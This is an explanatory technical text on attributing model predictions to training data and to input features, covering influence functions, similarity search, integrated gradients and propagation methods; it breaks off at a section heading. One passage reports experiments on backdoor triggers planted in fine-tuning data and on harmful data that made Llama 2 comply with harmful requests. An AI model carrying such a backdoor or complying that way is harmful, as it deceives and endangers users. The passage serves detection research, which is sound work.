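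Li and colleagues add two explanations of why influence functions can fail on large language models. One is that damping can outweigh the Hessian, reducing the formula to little more than a gradient dot product. Their results support this. In tests of whether each method finds training examples of the right class, a standard Hessian approximation called LiSSA always scored within a point of the plain dot product. They also argue that changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 (training it further on a small dataset) moved its weights by the same distance whether the data were benign or harmful, but the success rate of harmful requests rose by 0.24 percentage points with the benign data and 90.71 with the harmful data. This is a weak objection to influence functions, because they use the direction of the shift as well as its length.

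Accurate calculations of a training example's influence can disagree when they measure different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple classifier of clothing images, for which the effects could be computed accurately. It ranked training examples by the effect of one extra training step on each, and again by the effect of changing each example's weight very slightly and then fully re-optimising the model. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Removing an example and giving it more weight also produced different rankings, as did measuring the loss rather than the logit. A claim about influence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the output, the change to the data and the kind of retraining.

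The 2026 paper also identifies an experiment in which similarity is exactly influence. Freeze the representations $\phi$, keep only a linear output layer with weights $w$, and take one step that raises the output for the training example $x_k$ whatever its label. The step adds $\eta \, \phi(x_k)$ to $w$, so the output for a new input $q$ changes by

$$\eta \; \phi(q) \cdot \phi(x_k),$$

which is the dot-product similarity times a constant. Ordinary training is different, because each step depends on the label and the current error, and it changes the representations too.

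### Why similarity can look better than influence

Given these problems, a developer might expect influence functions to be imperfect but still better than similarity at finding the examples that matter. Li and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, on three datasets of 1,000 examples with known classes. For each test example they checked whether the top-ranked training example belonged to the same class. These are the results for Llama 2:

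| Method | Emotions (5 classes) | Sentence edits (10) | Arithmetic (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 26.7% | 14.0% | 98.0% |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 27.2% | 15.0% | 98.0% |
| Influence function (DataInf) | 33.2% | 39.0% | 99.0% |
| Representation similarity | 88.5% | 100% | 100% |

The test favours similarity because it assumes that the influential examples are those of the same class. It applies the same-class test of Hanawa and colleagues to language models, and it has the same weakness as evidence about causes. A model computes its answer directly from its last-layer representation, so examples that call for the same kind of answer are likely to have similar representations whether or not any of them influenced the prediction.

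In one check, the team fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method had selected. The examples selected by similarity gave better accuracy on emotions and sentence edits. That makes similarity a good way to pick data for teaching a task, but the result applies to whole subsets rather than to the example at the top of a user's list.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence of causation. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of 20 harmful examples and 230 benign ones. The model then complied with 90.48% of harmful requests, compared with 0.48% after fine-tuning on benign data alone, so the harmful examples as a group clearly caused the behaviour. Similarity ranked a harmful example first in 97.7% of cases, while DataInf did so in 7.3%. For a request about insider trading, similarity retrieved instructions for identity theft, while DataInf retrieved tips on recycling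 paper. Similarity was less good at finding the whole group, since only about half of its top 20 examples were harmful on Llama 2, and 16% on Mistral.

The harmful examples were also easy to tell apart from the rest by topic. Li and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026, fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on science questions with a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model give a wrong answer. Here the trigger worked only in certain contexts, and the training data also included harmless examples with the same trigger but correct answers. Similarity wrongly flagged 21% of these harmless examples, about twice the rate of random selection. TracIn, which sums gradient dot products over several points in training, flagged 0.1% when used to measure the effect on the answer's logit. Removing the top tenth of examples in TracIn's ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9%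 to about 5%.

Similarity does even worse at finding wrong labels. On photographs where a fifth of the labels were wrong, it scored 0.216 on a measure of detection, compared with 0.198 for random guessing. Similarity ignores the label, so a mislabelled cat still looks like any other cat. TracIn scored 0.602 when computed with the logit and 0.349 with the more usual loss. Retraining without the examples that TracIn ranked as most harmful by the logit raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points, whereas retraining without the examples that similarity picked lowered it.

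### Learning to predict the effect of training

The most direct comparison tests each method against retraining. For each of four datasets, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on 100 random subsets of the training data and recorded its loss on every test example. They measured how well each method's scores predicted which subsets would give the lower loss, using a rank correlation multiplied by 100. Similarity between last-layer representations averaged 3.86, while the best gradient method, an efficient form of influence function called LoGra, averaged 18.45. Last-layer similarity was therefore nearly useless for predicting the effect of training, although it had found the right class almost every time in the 2024 tests, which used different models and datasets.

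Their own method, AirRep, averaged 26.23. It starts from a text encoder with 30 million weights, which turns each example into a vector, and trains the encoder to predict influence:

1. Fine-tune a language model on each of 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples, and record its losses on held-out examples.
2. Take a held-out example and two subsets, and train the encoder to give the higher score to the subset that led to the lower loss.
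3. To score a subset, compare the test example's vector with a weighted average of the subset's vectors, in which the examples most strongly related to the test example count most.

The original encoder scored 7.65. Training it for the task raised this to 19.82, and the weighted average accounts for the rest of the gain. Once trained, AirRep needs about 80 times less computation than LoGra. The initial fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, but by the researchers' figures AirRep needs less overall beyond about 475,000 examples, even if a developer trains it from scratch.

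The same-class test was misleading on one of the datasets, which labels responses as safe or unsafe. The original encoder found an example with the matching label 90.6% of the time, compared with 87.2% for AirRep, but AirRep predicted the effect of retraining much better, with a correlation of 46.08 compared with 26.80.

AirRep computes its scores from the text of the examples, without using the network's activations or weights. Replacing the weights with random numbers would therefore leave the scores unchanged, so AirRep would fail the randomization test for faithfulness. It is better understood as a forecast of how training on some data will affect models of a certain kind than as an explanation of a particular network. The forecast is rough, since an average correlation of 0.26 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the test used groups of examples rather than single ones.

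Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Concept Influence* that using a single output as the target is part of the problem. One of their test outputs gave advice on violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Standard influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. The researchers replaced the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of $v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}})$, where $a$ is the vector of activations at one layer and $v$ is a direction in that layer associated with a trait such as "evil". The top-ranked data then concerned criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories. On all four of their datasets, removing the data ranked highest by this method and retraining weakened the trait more than removing the data ranked highest by standard influence functions.

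They also tried a much faster score, the dot product between $v$ and each training example's activations, which is a kind of similarity. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, against 1,161 seconds for influence functions. On a set of real conversations, training on only the 5% of examples that this method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset, and the model's "evil" rating fell from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. But the method sometimes failed completely when the harmful data were far from the test topics, as with a dataset of mistakes in maths problems. Similarity can therefore help identify causes in some settings, but the researchers only know which settings because they retrained the model.

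### Whether one method can stand in for another

Similarity takes less compute to calculate than influence, but the two can rank training examples very differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. Between them, the methods used parameter gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings from a separate text model, and shared words. The rank correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible, and this pattern changed little across models and tasks.

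They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only between methods that used the same source. Across sources, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with an accuracy above 0.65. The predictor has one adjustable weight per test input, so it can only copy or reverse the other method's order. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a Kendall correlation (the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely) with an absolute value of about 0.5, and 0.65 to about 0.3.

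The same reasoning casts doubt on Schoenegger and Roth's conclusion that one method can be a useful substitute for another despite a low correlation. They infer this from the finding that influence functions and plain gradient similarity predicted each other well, although their average rank correlation was negligible. But a predictor that can only copy or reverse a ranking would produce this result if the two methods' rankings matched on some inputs and were reversed on others. A developer would then have to run the more compute-intensive method anyway to find out whether the other method's ranking was reversed.

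The retrieved examples help explain the disagreements. Word overlap often matched examples on standard phrases from prompt templates. Activations and gradients sometimes grouped refusals of unsafe requests with questions about the model's knowledge cutoff date, though the two have no topic in common. The study involved no retraining, so its results can't show which method was right when they disagreed.

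### How many examples to show, and what the training set lacks

Even with a good ranking, the top few examples may make a poor explanation. In their paper on compact explanations, Schoenegger and Roth write that influence estimates often favour a few outliers, as they did in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues, and that the highest-ranked examples tend to repeat one another. Schoenegger and Roth compare sets of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples by how closely a weighted average of their parameter gradients can reproduce the gradient of the test example. A score of 0 decibels means the set does no better than a vector of zeros.

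With ten examples, the sets that DataInf rated most influential scored −22.87, while random sets scored −2.57. The examples it rated least influential scored best among its selections, at about −0.13, still slightly worse than showing no examples. The scores probably reflect outliers more than relevance. The weights in the average can't be negative and must add up to one, so a set of very long gradients cannot produce a short one. A score of −22.87 means the squared error was nearly 200 times the squared length of the gradient it was meant to reproduce. Sets chosen by word overlap scored far better, at 22.24.

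To reduce repetition, the researchers chose examples from the top 100 that also represented the rest of the 100. This raised the best score for word overlap to 30, but DataInf's most influential sets remained well below random. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) instead scores a set as a whole, by how much more uncertain the model would become about the test input without it. Ten near-copies then score little higher than one. None of this work establishes a best number of examples. A sensible approach is to fix the number in advance, merge near-duplicates, and check whether a slightly longer list would change the explanation.

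Retrieving more examples doesn't help if the training set contains nothing similar to the input. The search always returns the requested number of examples, so the user needs to see how close they are to the input. A developer can compare the distance to the nearest example with the usual distance for held-out inputs.

For fine-tuned language models, the search can miss relevant training data. The studies of Li, Sun, Kowal and Schoenegger all searched fine-tuning data, but language models acquire many of their abilities during pretraining, the earlier and far larger stage of training on general text. If a model fine-tuned on English film reviews correctly labels one in Portuguese, the search will return English reviews, even though the model learned Portuguese during pretraining.

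### What a retrieved example can support

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) present Steerling-8B, a language model that can show the training passages most similar to its output. They "do not claim training influence", since this would require estimating what would happen if the model were retrained. They require only that the model represents the passages similarly to its output.

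The system does not fully meet even that standard. The searchable index holds embeddings from a different model, and a small trained network translates Steerling's activations into that model's space, so the neighbours depend partly on how the other model arranges text. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same feature more loosely, as finding the "most influential" training examples.

If the search uses the network's own representations, a user may conclude that the retrieved example's representation is closer to the input's than those of the other examples searched, at that layer and by that measure. This can help a developer choose what to test. For example, if every example retrieved for a misclassified X-ray carries the same hospital stamp, the developer has good reason to cover the stamp and see whether the prediction changes.

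An example's similarity to the input doesn't show that the network gave its answer because of that example, or that deleting the example would change the answer. This matters when people want credit for their data or want a company to undo the data's effects. To support a causal claim, a developer can remove the retrieved examples as a group, retrain several times, and compare the results with those from removing random groups of the same size. Removing one review from 25,000 will often change the prediction less than ordinary variation between training runs does, in which case even retraining may not show whether the review mattered.

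## Gradient methods: simple gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Gradient methods use the input gradient to score the words in a new review, whereas a list of similar training reviews doesn't show which of those words the classifier depended on. Backpropagation finds this gradient by multiplying the derivatives of successive layers, from the output back to the input, so a single backward pass gives a number for every pixel value or every entry of a token's embedding. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each one separately and rerunning the network would take that many forward passes.

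Lyu and colleagues see two further advantages. Gradients are directly related, mathematically, to the input's effect on the output, and they reflect the whole computation between the two, while attention weights from a single layer leave out what the other layers do.

### Simple gradients

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed the gradient of the predicted probability as an explanation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to image networks, but took the gradient of the logit. The relevance of feature $i$ is then

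$$r_i(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

To draw a heat map, they run the image through the network, pick a class $c$ (usually the predicted one) and backpropagate from its logit to the pixels. They then take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three colour channels as the pixel's score. The justification is that any smooth function looks linear from close up. For a small change $\delta$ to the input,

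$$f_c(x + \delta) \approx f_c(x) + \sum_i \delta_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

so the derivatives play the part that the weights play in a linear model.

Taking the absolute values of gradients discards their sign, which can be informative. Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier that separates one species of iris from two others. The gradients showed that one of these two had petals too small for the first species and the other had petals too large. Absolute values would have given both the same explanation. The sign is harder to use with photographs, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one give gradients of opposite sign.

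Simonyan and colleagues also used their maps to locate objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five attempts per image, they failed on 46.4% of the images, compared with 29.9% for the winner of that year's challenge. This is a respectable result, since the winner had been given object locations in training and their network had seen only class labels. Matching an object's location is evidence that a map is plausible, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful.

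Simple gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution, as the earlier linear example showed. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a cat photograph, where the gradient shows how to make the image more cat-like but not what makes it a cat.

### Gradient times input

The obvious repair is to multiply each derivative by the value of its feature:

$$r_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

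In the linear example, $y = 0.1x_1 + 2x_2$ at (50, 1), gradient times input gives 5 and 2, the true contributions. It still needs only one backward pass. Lyu and colleagues credit the method to Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2015).

The gradient-times-input scores add up to the change in output that would occur between an all-zero input and $x$ if the gradient were constant along the way. This equals the actual change if the network is linear. It also equals the actual change if the network consists only of ReLUs, which compute max(0, *z*), and weighted sums without added constants (biases). Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient stays constant along the line from zero to $x$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore slightly too strict when they write, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the scores account for the whole output change only if the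 function is linear. Most real networks have biases, however.

Gradient times input always gives a feature with the value zero a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a classifier that recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as zero, the heat map can never highlight the ball. If the developer had first subtracted the average image from the data, as Simonyan and colleagues did, zero would stand for the average colour and the ball could show up. The heat map therefore depends on how the developer encodes the pixels. Smilkov and colleagues also warn that multiplying by the image can make a heat map look sharper simply because the image has sharp edges.

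### Saturation

A more serious defect affects both methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, demonstrate it with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0 there. Both methods give the only feature no credit, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

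Confident classifiers saturate in the same way. The derivative of a softmax probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$. In the running example, where the positive class has a probability of 0.936, the derivative is 0.060. At a probability of 0.999, it is 0.001. A review with overwhelming evidence can therefore have smaller gradients than one with just enough evidence to determine the class.

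Baehrens and colleagues had already described the problem using an imagined example of three clusters of points in a row, with the middle one in a class of its own. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of that class peaks, so the gradient is zero. They suggested using second derivatives there. These show that horizontal position matters but can't indicate a direction, since moving either left or right lowers the probability. Where the function is completely flat, the second derivatives are zero too.

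Sundararajan and colleagues defined an axiom, Sensitivity(a), that rules out this failure. It requires an attribution method to give a feature a non-zero score whenever an input and a baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature that the function doesn't depend on.

### Integrated gradients

If the output at the input $x$ differs from the output at a baseline $x'$, it must have changed somewhere in between, even if the function is flat at $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore collect gradients along the straight line from one to the other. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along. By the chain rule, its rate of change is a sum with one term for each feature:

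$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating each feature's term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's integrated gradient:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows in a line:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha) \, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$$

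Integrated gradients also satisfies Sensitivity(a). If only one feature differs from the baseline, the others have $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and score 0, so by completeness the one that differs receives the whole change in output. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1. As *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, completeness gives the size and sign of a score a definite meaning. A score of −0.2 means that the feature contributes −0.2 to the output difference, in the output's units.

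In practice a developer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

1. Choose the output $F$ and the baseline $x'$.
2. Create the inputs $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$ for $k = 1, \dots, m$.
3. Compute the gradient of $F$ at each of them.
4. Average the gradients, and multiply each feature's average by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

With one step and a baseline of zero, the procedure reduces to gradient times input.

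Any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$ gives complete attributions, but the individual scores depend on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles and have identical values. They concede that averaging over several paths is a reasonable alternative. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The first feature is smaller all along the straight line, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. An alternative method from economics switches the features on one at a time and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the last feature is switched on, and each feature is last in one of the orders, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

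Another of their axioms, implementation invariance, bears directly on faithfulness. It requires identical attributions for two networks that give the same output on every input. Integrated gradients satisfy it because derivatives depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this desirable because the scores could otherwise reflect accidents of training or architecture. But it also means that the method explains a network's reasoning only in the sense of explaining the function it computes. It cannot distinguish two networks that reach the same outputs by different steps, like the two sorting algorithms that Lyu and colleagues use as an example.

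Knowledge of the function can still expose a fault in the network. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They found that the architecture didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number and kinds of bonds contributed identically. This is better evidence than a convincing heat map, because they could check the explanation against the design of the network.

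### Which output to explain

All these formulas differentiate a single number, but a classifier has several to choose from, and the choice can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose one token in the running example adds 0.5 to the positive logit, 2 to the neutral logit and nothing to the negative one. The logits are 4, 1 and 0 with the token, and would be 3.5, −1 and 0 without it.

| Output | Without the token | With the token | Change |
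|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 |
| Positive probability | 0.960 | 0.936 | −0.024 |
| Positive logit minus neutral logit | 4.5 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Positive logit minus negative logit | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

The token gets a positive score when we explain the logit of the positive class, but a negative score when we explain its probability. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call such a feature a weak positive contributor and prove that its attribution to the probability is negative. They point out that a heat map with negative scores on the object itself can be correct, even though it may look like a mistake.

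Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits to probabilities for generating an image typical of a class, because an optimiser could raise the class's probability merely by lowering the other classes' logits. This isn't a strong reason to avoid the probability when explaining a prediction, since evidence against the other classes is part of the reason for the network's answer. Using the logit also has a drawback, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A token that did only this would get a high score without affecting the prediction.

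Explaining the difference between two logits avoids that problem and the flattening of the softmax near 0 and 1. It suits contrastive questions, such as why the classifier chose positive rather than neutral. With many classes, the runner-up is a natural choice for the second logit. The difference takes little extra work to explain because integrated gradients satisfy a linearity axiom, which means that subtracting one logit's attributions from the other's gives the attributions for the difference, provided the baseline is the same. The probability is a better target when a developer cares about the confidence that users see.

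### Which baseline to use

The baseline also helps determine what an attribution explains. Higgs and colleagues consider it an advantage of integrated gradients that the user has to state the baseline. In a linear model, each feature's integrated gradient is its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the linear example again gives 5 and 2. If the first feature is usually around 48, a baseline of (48, 0) may be more sensible, and it gives 0.2 and 2. Neither ranking is wrong, because the first explains why the output is 7 rather than 0, and the second why it is 7 rather than 4.8.

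Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions can be read as shares of the output. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, like a black image. An attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but attributions measured from that photograph would partly describe the microscope. For text they use all-zero embeddings, which don't correspond to any real token. They argue that this is reasonable because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

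If the baseline for integrated gradients is a black image, black pixels score zero, as they do with gradient times input, because any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) notes that dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, so a black baseline would give almost no importance to the lesion. Any other constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) instead averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the dataset, a method called expected gradients. The scores then explain how the output differs from the average output over the data.

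The choice of baseline can make a large difference in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a faithfulness measure where higher is better. The score was 0.156 with the default all-zero image, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. If a developer compares integrated gradients with another method using only a black baseline, the result may depend as much on the baseline as on the method.

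Researchers call what a baseline leaves out "missingness". According to *FRInGe* (2026), Sturmfels and colleagues argue that different baselines represent different notions of it. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) separates two such notions for medical scans. Basic missingness requires only a near-neutral network output for the disease. Semantic missingness also requires a plausible scan that closely resembles the patient's but shows no evidence of the disease. Black, blurred and noisy images do not achieve semantic missingness. Scans of other people are realistic, but their anatomy differs, so the line from such a baseline to the patient's scan passes through images that no patient could have. The paper recommends a counterfactual baseline, which is a version of the same scan without the disease. This fits a doctor's question well, but someone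 has to generate the healthy version, and the attributions will depend on what the generator changed.

Higgs and colleagues used the mean state of the Lorenz-63 system as their baseline and found that all three variables had little importance near the centre of the system's range, as the formula implies for inputs close to the baseline. They caution that in data with many dimensions the mean may be a state that never occurs, where the network's behaviour is hard to trust.

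### How many steps to take

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the scores and $F(x) - F(x')$, and it shows whether $m$ is large enough. In the saturation example, the exact attribution is 1. With 5 steps, two of the five points fall on the sloping part, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 and the gap is 20%. With 51 steps, the estimate is 0.98.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the gap within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. The number still varies widely:

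- *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining earth-system models, accounted for 99.42% of a change in predicted temperature with only 4 steps.
- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried between 100 and 1,500 steps on language models. Falcon, Llama and Mistral settled at around 500, while Qwen needed more, so the researchers used 1,000.

A developer should therefore measure the gap on the network at hand rather than copy a number from a paper.

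However, the check can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the error of the numerical integration, but this is the error in the total. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single integration step, with the gradient evaluated at the input, gives 2 and −2. Both pairs sum to 0, so the gap is zero even though the estimated scores are twice what they should be.

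The remedy is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. *GNN-VIEW* does this by computing the correlation between attributions at $m$ and $2m$ steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which integrates gradients to score paths through a network, reports a total error below 1% even at its smallest setting of 8 steps. It still compared each path's score with its value at 512 steps before choosing 64. Passing both checks shows only that the integral has been approximated accurately, since even a complete set of scores can leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

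### SmoothGrad

Heat maps of raw gradients are often noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. Smilkov and colleagues accept that the network may depend on these scattered pixels, but they conjecture that much of the noise is meaningless. They moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction, so that it looked the same and kept its label, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. If the gradient varies this much between indistinguishable images, its average over nearby images may be more informative than its value at one image.

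SmoothGrad makes $n$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. Baehrens and colleagues had earlier suggested in an appendix averaging gradients over a small box around the input to reduce the effect of outliers in the training data.

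Lyu and colleagues present SmoothGrad as a response to noise in integrated gradients, but Smilkov and colleagues motivate it by the noise in raw gradients. The difference matters because averaging does little about saturation. For $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves only 2.3% of the copies below 1, where the function has a slope of 1. The average gradient is therefore 0.023, while integrated gradients gives an attribution of 1. A developer can combine the two methods by averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies, but 50 copies with 200 steps each require 10,000 gradient computations for one image.

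SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, as simple gradients do, but for a smoothed model rather than the network that made the prediction. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of this smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the original network's average output over noisy copies of $x$. Many implementations take absolute values before averaging, and then the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If half the copies have a gradient of +1 at some pixel and half have −1, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. A report of SmoothGrad scores should therefore specify which version it used.

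The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from raw or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights stayed on the object. They also looked at images with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, to see whether the map for each class highlighted the right one. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to measure against and that the sharper maps might have a different cause from the one they proposed.

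Later measurements suggest that SmoothGrad's cleaner maps are worse than those of integrated gradients at identifying the pixels that most affect a prediction. Myana, Jha and Wu compared several methods on six ImageNet networks in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). On all six, SmoothGrad's maps overlapped more with the object, but they did worse on two other tests. One removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured the fall in the network's confidence, and the other revealed those pixels first and measured the rise. On ResNet101, for example, SmoothGrad scored 0.129 for overlap against 0.078 for integrated gradients, but 0.183 against 0.395 for revealing pixels. This is probably partly because removing a pixel tests its contribution, which SmoothGrad doesn't try to estimate. Even so, a developer who chose between the two methods by looking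 at the heat maps would have picked the one whose top-ranked pixels had less effect on the prediction.

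## Propagation methods: DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad work around the gradient's faults by computing it many times. Propagation methods need only one backward pass, in which they replace the ordinary derivative at some or all layers with a propagation rule. Lyu and colleagues list five of these methods: DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deep Taylor decomposition and DeepLIFT.

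These methods replace the derivative for different reasons. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation were designed to produce clear pictures of the patterns that activate a neuron. LRP was designed to divide the output among the pixels, which a plain gradient doesn't do, and DeepLIFT was designed to give scores that remain informative when neurons saturate. Unlike a derivative, a score from a custom rule has no fixed meaning beyond what the rule's designers can demonstrate.

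A network with two inputs is enough to show how the rules differ:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - 0.5x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

At $x = (1, 2)$, the hidden neurons are $h_1 = 3$ and $h_2 = 1$, so the output is 2. A small increase in $x_1$ raises $h_1$, but it raises $h_2$ twice as much, and $h_2$ lowers the output. The gradient is therefore 1 − 2 = −1 for $x_1$ and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for $x_2$, and gradient times input gives (−1, 3).

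### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced DeconvNet to show which part of an image activates a chosen neuron. They run the image through the network, set every other activation in that neuron's layer to zero, and send the remaining one back down to the pixels. Their network uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region. They record the position of each maximum on the way up and return the signal to that position on the way down.

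DeconvNet uses the same weights as ordinary backpropagation and differs from it only at the ReLUs. Let $z_j$ be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass, and $r_j$ the signal that reaches it from above in the backward pass. The methods pass different signals down:

| Method | Signal passed down |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $r_j$ if $z_j > 0$, otherwise 0 |
| DeconvNet | $\max(0, r_j)$ |
| Guided backpropagation | $\max(0, r_j)$ if $z_j > 0$, otherwise 0 |

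Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It applies both conditions. The method blocks negative signals because they come from neurons that lower the activation being visualised.

In the small network, $h_1$ receives a signal of 1 and $h_2$ a signal of −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the −1, so only the path through $h_1$ remains, and both inputs get a score of 1. DeconvNet gives the same result here because both neurons are active, but the two methods differ when a neuron is inactive. Suppose the output were $h_1 + h_2$ and the input (0, 2), so that $h_2$ is off. Guided backpropagation and the gradient would both give (1, 1), but DeconvNet would still send a signal through $h_2$ and give (3, 0.5).

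Blocking negative signals hides the fact that $x_1$ lowers the output. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje note that both methods can miss inputs that contribute negatively. Both can also miss inputs that contribute positively. In the saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the signal that reaches the ReLU is always −1, so both methods give $x$ a score of 0 everywhere, even at $x = 0.5$, where the true gradient is 1.

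The original evidence for guided backpropagation was purely visual. Springenberg and colleagues found that its images were sharper than those from DeconvNet and the plain gradient. Their network had no max-pooling, so they added it after training to give DeconvNet the positions it needs, which may have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage. As a control, they used a network trained with max-pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave the cleaner images.

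Zeiler and Fergus also relied mainly on inspecting images, but they added one check. They slid a grey square over three photographs and recorded both the activity of the strongest feature map (a grid of neurons that detect the same pattern) and the probability of the correct class. The activity dropped when the square covered the structure that DeconvNet had displayed. This is evidence that DeconvNet's images show what activates a feature map, but not that they explain the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls the subjectivity of such work a major limitation, since the interpretation usually rests on the researchers' own visual inspection.

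### Layer-wise relevance propagation

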